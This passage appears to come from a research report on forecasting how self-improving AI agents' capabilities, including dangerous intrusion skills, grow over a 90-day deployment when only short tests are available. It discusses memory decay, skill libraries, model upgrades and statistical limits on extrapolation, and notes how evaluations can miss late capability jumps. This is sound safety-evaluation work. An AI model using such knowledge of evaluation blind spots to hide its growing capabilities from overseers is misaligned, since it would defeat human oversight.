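Another view is that skills combine. Five skills form 10 pairs, and 235 form 27,495 (own calculation), so if even a small, constant share of pairs made something new possible, growth could speed up as the library expanded. The results fit the coverage view, but combinations had little chance to matter in the experiment because the agent answered separate questions and saw the same practice questions in every round. On GAIA, most of the skills it had improved in practice were never used in the test because no test question was similar enough. On 342 unseen exam questions, the full system scored 38.7%, compared with 17.9% for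 a version that could not revise its skills. This is good evidence that the skills transfer within a subject, but it comes from one test at the end, so it does not show whether the transferable gains were speeding up or slowing down.

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this because it is designed around prerequisites. It arranges 100 tasks in each of five fields from easy to hard, with tasks placed early if they seemed likely to teach something useful for later ones. In finance, an agent starts by finding single figures in a table, then calculates percentage growth and financial ratios, and later writes a program to calculate a company's cost of capital. The researchers ran three models through each sequence, once with everything wiped between tasks and once with the agent keeping its context, feedback and skills.

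Keeping experience improved the average score in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field, by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. The skill library contributed little to this. In a comparison covering two models and three fields, agents averaged 0.469 when they kept nothing, 0.585 when they kept only their context and feedback, and 0.582 when they also maintained a library. Written skills helped more on tasks where the answer had to match exactly, but context alone did better on most open-ended work, possibly because the skills tied agents to earlier solutions.

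The size of a library was a poor measure of progress. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205 skills across the five fields and reused them often. GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote 384 but used them less. A language model graded the skills, giving GPT-4o's an average of 5.68 and GPT-5.3-Codex's an average of 7.94. Guan and colleagues conclude that the weaker model accumulated task-specific fragments instead of merging them into general procedures. Rapid growth in a deployed agent's library could therefore be a sign of poor learning. How often the agent reuses old skills in new work is a better sign that its capabilities may start to grow faster.

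If skills unlock one another, the advantage of keeping experience should grow between the 10th task and the 100th. This would be easy to check because the two conditions used the same tasks in the same order, but Guan and colleagues report only averages over whole sequences. The sequences also left limited room for the effect, since earlier tasks had covered, on average, only 35.5% of the core skills that a task required.

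None of these libraries shows growth speeding up. Nor does the graphic design agent studied by Du and colleagues, which made most of its gains in the first round. This is some evidence that adding a skill library doesn't normally cause rapid acceleration. It is weaker evidence about a 90-day deployment, because the studies mostly used short, separate tasks and took few measurements, so they could have missed a change of pace.

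### Late jumps in robot learning

Jumps do appear in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which a coding agent controlled various robots, mostly in simulation. The agent practised a task for a set number of episodes, wrote a control program and kept notes on its failures, while the language model's weights stayed fixed. The researchers then tested the finished program on unseen scenes. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over 11 tasks with dexterous robot hands and listed separately for two humanoid robot tasks, DoubleDesk and P&PBox.

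| Practice episodes | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hands, average | 31.9 | 44.8 | 86.9 | 91.3 | 96.7 | – | – |
| Humanoid, DoubleDesk | 0.0 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 28.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 56.7 |
| Humanoid, P&PBox | 0.0 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 83.3 |

A straight line in log time through the first two averages for the robot hands would predict 58% success after eight episodes, but the actual figure was 87%. The forecast therefore missed by 29 points at an extrapolation ratio of only two (own calculation). Almost all of the jump came from five tasks on which the agent's success rate rose from below 3% after four episodes to at least 84% after eight. One would expect this if a program fails completely until every step works. For example, a robot that can find and grasp a cup but drops it on the way still scores zero.

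The humanoid results look even more like the developer's problem. On DoubleDesk, the success rate stayed at about 25–28% as practice increased from 16 to 64 episodes, then the success rate doubled at 128 episodes. An evaluator who stopped at 64 would have seen practice double twice without improvement and could have taken this as evidence of a ceiling.

However, each point on these curves comes from a separate session with a different number of practice episodes, rather than from one agent as it kept practicing, and results varied a lot between sessions. On one of the hand tasks, the program succeeded in 100% of tests after eight episodes, 55% after 16 and 93% after 32. Some of the apparent plateaus and jumps may therefore be luck. The jumps on the five hand tasks are harder to attribute to luck, because they all occurred between the same two amounts of practice and success on each task stayed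 above 50% in the longer sessions.

Huang and colleagues also showed that skills from separate sessions can be combined. A mobile robot learned to park an office chair, stack cups, carry a bucket and move a box, and stored a program for each. Given a single instruction to tidy a room, the agent combined these programs into a six-stage sequence. It wrote extra code where they didn't fit together, and after two failed grasps it changed the chair program to grip 4 cm deeper. The bucket and box programs needed changes to only about 25 of more than 1,200 lines. The agent also saved a new routine for reaching with the hand, and then used it with both the chair and the cups.

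This is the clearest example of learned skills making a larger task possible. Each stored program had already worked on its own, so an evaluator who tested only the full tidying task would have missed most of the agent's progress. But it is one demonstration, and it doesn't measure whether the agent learned new skills faster as it went on.

### Plateaus in human learning

Psychologists have debated a similar pattern in people since the 1890s. In *Studies in the Physiology and Psychology of the Telegraphic Language* (1897), Bryan and Harter measured how quickly telegraph students could send and receive Morse code from week to week. Sending speed rose fairly smoothly. Receiving speed stalled for weeks, just below the rate required for main-line work, and then rose again. In a second study in 1899, they explained the stall as a hierarchy of habits. Students learned to recognise letters, then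 words, then phrases, and could not attend to the higher level until the lower one had become automatic.

Later evidence for the plateau was mixed. In *The Phantom Plateau* (1958), Keller reviewed research on Morse learners and argued that a plateau was not a general feature of learning the code. A few striking curves had shaped textbook accounts for half a century, which is a good reason to be cautious about the humanoid results above.

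Modern data suggest that average performance across many learners tends to follow a smooth curve of diminishing gains, while individuals improve less evenly. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (2015), Donner and Hardy analysed 25,280 people's results on four cognitive tasks, with 500 measurements per person. Several such curves joined together fitted individual results better than a single curve, even after allowing for the model's greater flexibility. At the joins, performance typically dipped briefly and then rose above its earlier level, which they interpret as a switch to a better strategy. If agents behave similarly, recording only the best score so far would hide the dip, and averaging over many runs would hide the switch.

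Storing a procedure as code has an effect on an agent comparable to making a skill automatic in a person, though the mechanisms differ. In one simulated task, loading a car, Huang and colleagues' agent spent 123 minutes working out its actions in its first successful attempt. By the last attempt, it relied mostly on its own program and needed only 4 minutes. Savings like this leave more time for harder problems and could speed up later learning, but they are limited by whatever the agent cannot automate. The simulation itself still took over an hour per attempt, so cutting thinking time 31-fold made the whole attempt at most about three times as fast (own calculation).

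## Can growth stall, reverse or be reset during a deployment?

Stored experience helps an agent only while it is correct and the agent can find it. Over 90 days, some notes will turn out to be wrong, others will go out of date, and the store may become too large to search well. Any of these can stall or reverse the agent's growth. People also change agents during a deployment, for example by replacing the model, and the curve from the first three days then describes a different system. But many of these setbacks can be undone, so an agent that has stalled for weeks may suddenly start improving again.

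### One wrong note

Anthropic's November 2026 study of agent memory tested what its Claude models write down and what happens when a note is wrong. In one experiment, Claude played the video game Pokémon Red with a folder of notes that it could read and edit. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), describes the runs. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. The much newer Claude Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus a top-level file of goals and rules, and had won four badges. Claude Opus 5.5 also kept only a few notes and finished the game.

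As with GPT-4o's large skill library, Sonnet 3.7's fast-growing memory was not a sign of progress. The model created a file for every battle, item and character. These files went out of date as the game moved on, and it spent more and more of its time on them. Around step 10,000 it started its fourth master folder, then spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move in the game. Fable 5 saved only what the screen didn't show, such as plans and rules it had tested. Fable 5 is also a far stronger model and would probably have got further with any notes, so the comparison doesn't prove that keeping fewer files wins more badges.

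A second experiment isolates the effect of a single note. Claude had to cross Mt. Moon, a cave with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. Near the entrance is a one-way ledge that drops the player back onto the road they came from. Claude used a nearby building as a landmark and wrongly noted that it stood on the east side, which would have meant Claude had already crossed the mountain. Claude then walked off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so it concluded that it had only gone a little too far west.

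With the false note, Claude fell back to the earlier road three times, gave up and retreated to the previous town. It had not reached the next city when the run ended. For comparison, the researchers ran dreaming, Anthropic's offline review of an agent's memory, on the folder with the false note. The review compared the notes with the transcripts, found the error and rewrote the entry. With the corrected note, Claude walked straight back to the mountain and reached the next city.

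On a growth curve, this would appear as a plateau followed by an upward break, even though only a note changed and the model and its tools stayed the same. The experiment compares just two runs, so we can't tell from it how often repairs have such a large effect. If the developer's software reviews memory once a week, a 72-hour test will end before the first review, and the fitted curve won't reflect any repairs.

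These plateaus can also last longer than the test. According to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a review of Claude's early attempts at the game, one run took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, while an average person finishes the whole game in 26 hours.

Wrong notes can persist because agents trust them. *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) describes one team's use of about a dozen agents over months. Each agent kept a file of notes, which it loaded in every session and added to. A confident entry could make an agent skip a search because it assumed it already had the answer, or prefer the entry to a fresh result that contradicted it. The agent was then unlikely to discover the mistake by itself.

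### Facts that go out of date

A note can also be correct when the agent writes it and wrong later. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes an agent that, after only two weeks with persistent memory, reported a vendor's approval as pending a week after Bronsdon had cleared it. Bronsdon also cites a survey of 435 papers that found researchers focus more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or discarding it.

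*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm outdated notes can do. In the main test, a program worked through 160 tasks that each required choosing a tool. Partway through, the researchers changed which tool was correct without telling the program. They repeated the test 50 times for each type of memory. The table shows the success rates after the change.

| Type of memory | Success rate after the change |
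|---|---|
| Keeps every note in use | 21% |
| No memory | 31% |
| Wipes its memory after detecting failure | 80% |
| Retires individual notes that new results contradict | 95% |

The memory that kept every note worked well before the change. Afterwards, it led the program to keep choosing the old tool, and the program did worse than with no memory. The gap was about the same when the program ran real code on real files (20% with every note kept, 30% with no memory). The best method still failed on the first few tasks after a change, because it retired a note only after several results had contradicted it.

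The choices in these tests came from a fixed program, not a language model. This isolates the effect of the memory, but it doesn't show how often a strong model would follow an outdated note. Such a model might notice that the note is old, or that a tool keeps failing. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues give a general condition for when memory does more harm than good:

ξη > b

Here ξ is the probability that the memory supplies an outdated value, η is the probability that the agent follows it, and b is the benefit from notes that are still correct. A better model will probably have a lower η, but ξ can rise throughout a deployment if nobody removes old notes.

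In a hypothetical example, an agent writes notes at a constant rate and half of them go out of date within 30 days. It uses one randomly chosen note per job. A correct note raises its success rate by 30 percentage points, and an outdated one lowers it by 30. The table shows how the memory's average effect changes (own calculations).

| Day | Share of notes out of date | Effect of memory on success rate |
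|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | +28 points |
| 30 | 28% | +13 points |
| 60 | 46% | +2 points |
| 90 | 58% | −5 points |

A three-day test would show a large and nearly constant benefit from the memory, although it becomes harmful after about day 69. If someone removed the outdated notes on day 90, the success rate would immediately rise by about 35 points. Deleting the whole memory would raise it by 5 points (own calculations). The developer can't treat a decline as evidence that the agent has lost a dangerous skill, because a routine clean-up could quickly restore its performance. The longer the notes have been decaying, the more a clean-up would raise the success rate.

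### Notes the agent can't find

Correct notes don't help an agent that fails to retrieve them, and retrieval tends to get harder as the store grows. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues tested their best method on questions about facts that changed over the course of a text, with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing the answers. The method got 89% of the questions right when the text was about 6,000 tokens long, 68% at 32,000 tokens and none at 262,000. When a question required combining several facts, it got only 4% right even with the shortest text.

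The longest text was about 44 times as long as the shortest (own calculation), which is the same order of magnitude as the developer's extrapolation ratio of 30. However, the software found entries by matching words and passed a fixed number of them to the model, so much of the decline may reflect a crude search method that an operator could replace during a deployment. The longer tests also used no more than 100 questions.

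In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a post on the blog of the company Hatchery, Kumar (2026) reports that agents which search their own raw logs outperform specialised memory systems on the major memory benchmarks, and that this approach works better as models improve. Kumar also reports that dreaming added nothing with strong models. This seems to conflict with the Pokémon result, but the logs in that case also contained the information that corrected the note, so an agent that searched them before acting might not have needed the repair.

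theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, reports the opposite experience with software work. Agents that could search transcripts of past sessions did no better than those that could not, as long as they had other sources of context. The author's company had built a product around the idea, so the finding goes against its own interests. Both results could be right, since memory benchmarks tend to ask for facts that appear only in the history, while a software agent can find much of what it needs in the code.

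The benefit of a growing memory depends on what else the agent can consult. Anthropic's researchers had agents based on Opus 5 build a wiki from about 350,000 internal company files, then graded their answers to 25 questions about the files against a list of criteria. As the number of dreaming sessions rose from 2 to 128, the share of criteria met by agents that had only the wiki rose from 13% to 48%. For agents that could also search the files, it rose from 54% to 61%, compared with 53% for search alone. An evaluator who disables search during a test, perhaps to see learning more clearly, could therefore greatly overestimate how much a deployed agent that can search will gain from its memory.

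Some growth adds nothing useful. On another task, the agents turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a 68-page wiki of 203 kilobytes.

### Separating memory from everything else

Scores may fall because later tasks are harder, rather than because memory is failing. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) controls for task difficulty by running every system twice, with and without its accumulated experience. The benchmark covers software engineering, signal processing, disease outbreak forecasting, database queries, a strategy game and sales forecasting. Each area has hidden regularities that an agent can only learn by working through a series of problems.

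In the database test, for example, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for some products and dollars for others. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

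The gain on a question is the reward with experience minus the reward of the same system without it. To compare different areas, the researchers divide the average gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (average with experience − average without) / (maximum − average without)

A system that averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, on a scale with a maximum of 1, has a normalised gain of 25% (own calculation). The best result in the study was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its complete history in view. The same model achieved 18.2% when it had to maintain a notepad instead. ACE, a memory-management system that updates a playbook after each problem, achieved 8.6% and cost more to run than any other system. Agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

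This ranking may not carry over to a 90-day deployment, because an agent can only use its complete history while that history fits into the model's context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. An agent that reads and writes 50,000 tokens an hour would fill a window of one million tokens in 20 hours (own calculation). It then has to condense its history or rely on notes, so it loses the complete record that produced its early growth. A 72-hour test would include this change, but it would miss it for a slower agent, which might not fill its window until the second week.

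Newer models also make better use of notes. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's study, reports that with a folder of notes, the average reward on the database test rose from 0.564 to about 0.82 for Opus 5 and from 0.655 to 0.838 for Opus 5.5. If 1 is the maximum, both gains are more than half of what was possible (own calculation). These figures aren't directly comparable with Asawa and colleagues' 25.4%, which is an average over all six areas, but they suggest that the weakness of written memory was partly due to the models at the time.

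Even so, *AgentCL*, another benchmark of learning over sequences of tasks, found that memory often brought little improvement on tasks held back from the sequence and sometimes made agents worse. For the developer, the most useful part of *Continual Learning Bench* is its comparison between an agent with experience and one without. If both decline, the tasks or the environment have probably become harder. If only the experienced agent declines, its memory is the likely cause.

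### Changes from outside

All the problems so far come from what the agent stores. Operators can also change an agent's performance directly, sometimes by more than weeks of accumulated experience would.

Replacing the model is the most obvious way to reset an agent's growth during a deployment. *EdgeBench* estimates that agents' learning speed doubled about every three months across leading models released since September 2025. The benchmark appeared in July 2026, so the trend covers only about ten months, or three doublings. It also compares different models rather than tracking one agent over time. If the trend continued, the best model available at the end of a 90-day deployment would learn about twice as fast as the best one at the start.

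Making an agent faster does little once its score has levelled off. If GPT-5.5 reached every score in half the time, it would score about four points higher after six hours of work but only 0.3 points higher at day 90, according to its fitted curve with a ceiling of 60. Raising the ceiling matters much more. On the published fits, GPT-5.4 would score about 51 after 90 days of continuous work, while its successor, GPT-5.5, would reach that score in less than a day, starting from nothing (own calculations). The ceilings are uncertain, but these figures illustrate how an upgrade on day 45 could make a previously accurate forecast wrong.

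An upgraded agent still inherits its predecessor's notes and skills, so its new growth curve doesn't start from zero. The old curve doesn't describe the new model, and a curve measured with an empty memory leaves out what the new model inherits. The upgrade may change performance by more than the model's own improvement would suggest. In Anthropic's database test, Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten. A new model might therefore benefit immediately from useful notes that its predecessor wrote but ignored. It would also inherit the mistakes, and Sonnet 4.6's notes were largely untested guesses.

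Much smaller changes can also have large effects. Anthropic's researchers added an instruction telling Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and test its guesses, which nearly doubled its score. When they told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both models lost most of the benefit of memory. An operator might regard either edit as routine maintenance, but each could cause a break in the growth curve within a day.

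An agent's performance also depends on the software around the model. *Continual Harness* compared two systems that use the same model and let the agent improve its own tools and skills as it works. On the public games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, one system scored 20.54% for $774 and the other scored 8.25% for $5,674. If the developer moved an agent from the weaker system to the stronger one in week five, its performance could more than double without any change to the model.

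New tools and permissions can turn existing skills into new capabilities. An agent may have learned to move between machines on a network but lack the password for the first one. Once someone gives it access, its success rate on the full task could jump from zero to a high level. Changes in the environment can also raise or lower the agent's success rate. A software update on the target network might introduce a weakness the agent already knows how to exploit, or make its notes useless.

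### Keeping the curve interpretable

A growth curve that spans any of these events is several curves joined together, so evaluators need to know when each event happened. The log should therefore include the date of every change to the model, instructions, tools, permissions and memory software, every known change to the environment, and every time someone deleted, restored or cleaned the memory. Emptying the memory resets the deployment age to zero, and restoring an earlier version returns the age to what it was when that version was saved. Replacing the model leaves the age unchanged, but scores from before and after shouldn't be fitted with a single curve.

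Commercial products already provide some of this information. Anthropic's memory system, for instance, logs which agent and session produced each entry and lets developers roll changes back. With saved copies of the memory, evaluators could also test the old and new models, each with the old memory and with an empty one. Comparing the four scores would show how much of a jump came from the new model itself and how much from the way it uses the memory it inherited.

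Evaluators also need current scores alongside best-so-far scores, because best-so-far scores can never fall. The table shows an imaginary agent's scores, out of 100, over 60 days.

| Day | Event since the previous row | Current score | Best so far | Current score with empty memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 30 | None logged | 41 | 52 | 30 |
| 45 | New model | 49 | 52 | 42 |
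| 60 | Outdated notes removed | 63 | 63 | 42 |

In the best-so-far column, the agent appears to level off for six weeks and then improve suddenly. The other columns show that by day 30 the benefit of its memory had fallen from 20 points to 11, while the agent without memory did as well as before, which suggests that its notes were going out of date. The new model raised the score with an empty memory by 12 points but the agent's actual score by only 8, because the old notes were still holding it back. Removing them added 14 points and gave the agent its highest score yet. An evaluator with only the best-so-far scores might have wrongly concluded on day 45 that the agent had reached a ceiling.

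## How far past the tested time is a forecast justified?

Published forecasts of agents' growth extend much less far beyond the tested time than the developer needs. The extrapolation ratio was about 1.8 in *EdgeBench* and 1.5 to 1.7 in the forecasts by Zheng and colleagues. For a 90-day claim, the ratio is 30 after a 72-hour test and 180 after a 12-hour test. None of the published forecasts covers even one doubling of time, while the developer needs almost five doublings after the longer test and seven and a half after the shorter one (own calculations).

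GPT-4's error was successfully forecast from much smaller training runs, so a large ratio doesn't rule out an accurate forecast. But the developer has no comparable record of forecasts for agents. Evaluators can start building one from the runs they already have.

### Rolling tests

In a rolling test, an evaluator makes forecasts from several points in a run, keeping the extrapolation ratio fixed. With a 72-hour run and a ratio of 2, the evaluator fits the curve to the first 6 hours and predicts hour 12, then uses 12 hours to predict hour 24, 24 to predict hour 48, and 36 to predict hour 72. Each fit uses only the scores from its own window, and the evaluator chooses the formula and fitting method before looking at later scores. The evaluator then measures how large the errors are, whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low, and how often the prediction interval contained the actual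 score. Repeating the test at higher ratios shows how quickly the errors grow.

Software engineers have used a similar procedure for decades. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses formulas that predict how often a program will fail as programmers find and fix its faults. No formula works for every program, and engineers can't tell in advance which one will suit a new program, so they apply many formulas to the program's own failure record and gradually learn which predictions to trust. Littlewood and Strigini call these techniques "sophisticated forms of extrapolation" and warn that they work only if the future failure process resembles the observed one.

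The six average scores that *EdgeBench* reports for each model allow a small demonstration of forecasting with a straight line in log time. The table shows the forecast errors in points out of 100, with a plus sign where the forecast was too high (own calculations).

| Model | Hours 2–4 used to predict hour 8 (ratio 2) | Hours 2–6 used to predict hour 12 (ratio 2) | Hours 2–4 used to predict hour 12 (ratio 3) |
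|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +2.6 | +3.0 | +5.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | +1.1 | +1.2 | +2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.3 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.0 | +1.7 | +2.1 |

The average absolute error is 1.3 points at a ratio of 2 and 2.2 points at a ratio of 3. Most forecasts were too high because the models' scores levelled off while the line kept rising.

For GLM-5.1 the line was almost perfect, but a log-sigmoid curve with its ceiling fixed at 50 also passes the same three tests, with errors of less than one point. When both are fitted to all six scores, the line forecasts 71 for day 90 and the curve forecasts 49. At hour 72 they would differ by only about 4.5 points (own calculations). An evaluator could therefore forecast accurately at ratios of 2 and 3 and still not know which of two very different forecasts for day 90 to believe.

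Small errors can also add up over successive doublings. Suppose a method forecasts one doubling of time acceptably in 90% of cases, and failures at successive doublings are independent. Over a ratio of 30, which is about five doublings, it would get every doubling right only about 60% of the time (own calculation). This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that growth in the third month is as predictable as growth on the first day.

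An evaluator can test a ratio of 30 within a 72-hour run by fitting the curve to the first 2.4 hours and predicting hour 72. The test is worth running, and a failure would be strong evidence against the method. A success would be weaker evidence for it, because the forecast would cover only the agent's first three days, when its notes are still fresh and its skill library is small. The test would not detect any change in growth caused by a weekly memory review or a skill that takes a month to learn. A rolling test with the same ratio that starts from 72 hours takes the full 90 days.

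### The shelf-life rule for drugs

Drug manufacturers face a similar problem, because they want to sell a medicine with a two-year shelf life before they have stored it for two years. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes guidelines that drug regulators in many countries use. Its older guideline on stability data, Q1E, limited the shelf life to twice the tested period or 12 months beyond it, whichever was shorter.

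The April 2025 draft of ICH's new Q1 guideline keeps this limit for synthetic drugs that are stored at room temperature and hardly change in testing. For refrigerated drugs, the limit is one and a half times the tested period and no more than six months beyond it. ICH adopted the final guideline in November 2026. The limits given here are those of the draft, which the final version modifies in several ways, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*.

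Under the limit of twice the tested period, a 72-hour test of the developer's agent would allow a claim up to day 6. A 90-day claim would require 45 days of testing, or 60 days under the stricter limit for refrigerated drugs (own calculations).

The limit applies even to a drug whose measurements barely change. A straight line through them might take decades to reach the point where the drug becomes unacceptable, but the manufacturer still can't claim a shelf life that long. ICH explains that measurements let a manufacturer check the assumed pattern of change within the tested period, but "no such internal check is possible" beyond it. Manufacturers also have to confirm an extrapolated shelf life with later data. Similarly, the developer's flat third day supports a low forecast but can't show that the flat stretch will last.

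Two other parts of the draft would make agent forecasts more cautious. Manufacturers assess each property of a drug separately, and the property with the shortest predicted life sets the limit for the whole product. An evaluator who followed this rule would forecast each dangerous skill separately instead of averaging over tasks. For drugs that degrade quickly at first and then more slowly, the draft lets a manufacturer fit a straight line if this gives the more cautious result. But measurements from the slower period can make the line less steep and the predicted shelf life too long. Flat scores from an agent's second and third days could similarly make a forecast too low.

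Ermer (2025), in *The Draft ICH Q1 Guideline*, asks how much change the draft counts as "little". He also points out that ICH is inconsistent about more elaborate models, because it allows longer extrapolations with them but says they don't replace long-term studies.

The ratio of 2 is arbitrary, and chemists have much better reasons for using it than AI evaluators would. They can often assume that a synthetic drug breaks down at a constant rate, and they have decades of measurements on similar products. Biological drugs don't reliably follow such a simple pattern, so ICH excludes them from the standard route to extrapolation. It allows extrapolation only for well-understood biological products that show no meaningful change. An agent that learns from varied work is probably more like a biological drug than a synthetic one. A ratio of 2 therefore seems generous for agents until evaluators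 have their own record of successful forecasts.

Health economists often extrapolate further than drug manufacturers do. A cancer trial may end while half the patients are still alive, but a health service deciding whether to pay for the treatment needs to know how long patients will live on average. Economists fit several survival curves to the trial data and compare the extrapolated parts with death rates in the general population and with long-term records of similar patients. These comparisons can rule out some curves, such as one that gives elderly cancer patients a lower death rate than healthy people of the same age. Evaluators can't yet do this for agents, because nobody has long-term records of how large numbers of agents developed.

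### What 72 uneventful hours show on their own

Suppose the developer ignores the growth curve and considers only that the agent never completed a dangerous intrusion during the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence this kind of evidence provides when software has run without failing.

They assume that the event happens at a constant but unknown rate λ, so the chance of seeing none in a time t is e^(−λt). To represent ignorance, the evaluator starts with a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible. After a time t without the event, the updated probability density for λ is t e^(−λt). Averaging over it gives the chance that a further time T will also pass without the event:

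P = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λT) × t e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + T)

The chance that an uneventful run stays uneventful is the tested time divided by the total time, meaning the tested time plus the forecast time. After 72 uneventful hours, the chance of another 72 is 50%, and the chance of another 90 days (2,160 hours) is 72 / (72 + 2,160), or about 3% (own calculation).

The 3% figure measures how little the uneventful test shows by itself. It does not mean that the agent has a 97% chance of becoming dangerous. Under the uniform prior, a rate of once a minute is as plausible as a rate of once a century, which nobody would believe about a particular agent. The calculation also ignores the agent's scores, so an agent that barely got started on any intrusion gets the same 3% as one that failed only at the last step. Any further confidence has to come from other evidence, such as how far the agent's scores are from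 the dangerous level.

The result also depends on the choice of prior. Another common prior for representing ignorance gives 18% instead of 3% (own calculation). Littlewood and Strigini note that such details can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude, like those in the cases they studied. Aircraft software, for example, may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. The developer's gap is only a factor of 30, so the prior has a visible effect, but both figures are far too low to support a safety claim.

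For 95% confidence in 90 uneventful days under the uniform prior, the developer would need 1,710 uneventful days of testing, or almost five years. Prior evidence can substitute for testing in this calculation, but after a three-day test it would have to be worth the other 1,707 days (own calculations). In a similar example from Littlewood and Strigini, an engineer who has tested a program for 1,000 hours can give it an even chance of running for a million hours only if they already held essentially that belief before the test.

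Their data on a program under repair support this. After its 40th failure, engineers had tested it for 22 times as long as the estimated average time to its next failure. After the 130th failure, they had tested it for 70 times as long. The worst faults tend to show up first, so each further improvement takes longer to find and confirm. The developer, by contrast, hopes to make a claim about a period 30 times as long as the test. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that such testing can very rarely demonstrate extremely high reliability.

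A record of earlier forecasts could provide some of the missing evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, with no other evidence, a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses has an expected (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding again. If a forecasting method had been right about ten agents over 90 days, the chance of it being right about the next one would be 92%. Reaching 95% would take 18 correct forecasts (own calculations). The formula assumes that the new agent resembles the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini doubt this assumption even for ordinary software, because engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. A new model with different memory software would be at least as hard to compare with its predecessors.

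### Total hours and deployment age

A developer who needs 1,710 days of evidence might run 570 agents for three days each. If the rate is constant, this works as well as running one agent for nearly five years. Running many copies at once is a sensible way to look for rare faults in ordinary software, which doesn't change as it runs. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. If 5,000 customers run such a program continuously, one of them will run into a given such fault about once a year.

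Assuming a constant rate for an agent that accumulates experience means assuming that it is no more likely to become dangerous on day 80 than on day 1, whatever it has learned in between. The developer is trying to find out whether that is true. A hundred three-day runs add up to 300 days, more than three times the planned deployment, but no agent runs for longer than three days, so a capability that appears only at day 30 cannot show up in them.

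Medical researchers report how many patients they were still following at each point in a trial. Following 1,000 patients for one year gives them a lot of data about the first year but no direct evidence about the second. Evaluators could likewise report how many runs reached day 3, day 10 or day 30, instead of only the total hours.

The table compares three ways to use 270 agent-days of testing. For each, it gives the 95% upper limit on the chance that a deployed agent will become dangerous by day 90, assuming that none did in testing. Each column is based on a different assumption about how the daily risk changes with time since deployment (own calculations).

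| Test | Risk falls with the square root of age | Constant risk | Risk rises in proportion to age | No risk before day 30, constant afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 runs of 3 days | 17% | 63% | over 99.9% | no limit |
| 9 runs of 30 days | 44% | 63% | 95% | no limit |
| 3 runs of 90 days | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% |

The short runs give the best result if the risk is concentrated in the first days, as it might be for an agent that learns quickly and then stalls. They are nearly worthless if the risk grows with experience. The three long runs give a poor limit, but it is the same in every column because it doesn't depend on how the risk changes with age. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 runs of 90 days (own calculation). Evaluators could do better by using the scores as well as the fact that nothing happened, but they would then need a growth curve again.

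A developer with limited resources probably needs many short runs to measure how much agents differ and a few long runs to observe them at the relevant ages.

Letting the parallel agents share a memory doesn't fully solve the problem either. Thirty agents accumulate 2,160 agent-hours in three days, as many as one agent working for 90 days. But if each skill depends on the one before, all thirty may spend the three days on the same early skill. ByteDance's continuous runs did better than repeated restarts of the same total length, even within a day.

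### Longer pilot runs

The most direct way to test an older agent is to run a long pilot. For a 90-day claim, a 45-day pilot would reduce the extrapolation ratio to 2, and a 30-day pilot to 3. The main assumption is that the pilot agent's work resembles the deployed agent's, including the quality of its feedback and the tools it can use. An agent that spends six weeks on a fixed set of practice tasks may not learn what a deployed agent would.

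Waiting also creates the risk of switching to a newer model during the pilot, which would make the early results out of date. The delay may be hard to accept commercially when competitors release new models every few weeks.

The developer could instead start the pilot slightly before the deployment, say three days, and keep both running. The pilot agents would then always be three days older than the deployed ones. If they also stay ahead in their learning, they will show any new capability before the deployed agents acquire it. This replaces a 90-day forecast with a series of three-day ones. ICH similarly requires manufacturers to keep testing stored batches after a drug has gone on sale.

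However, an older agent isn't necessarily more capable. With five pilot agents and 100 deployed ones that are otherwise alike, the fastest learner will be a deployed agent about 95% of the time (own calculation). The pilots' three-day head start may not offset that agent's faster learning, especially late in the deployment, when three days is a small part of an agent's age. The developer would also need to notice the warning and stop the deployed agents in time.

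### Faster task streams

Evaluators can sometimes fit months of experience into a shorter test. An agent on the AI Village's earlier schedule of 20 hours a week would complete 90 days' worth of active hours in under 11 days if it worked without pause (own calculation). An agent that already works around the clock has no idle time to remove, but evaluators could still speed it up with faster hardware or simulated tools that respond immediately.

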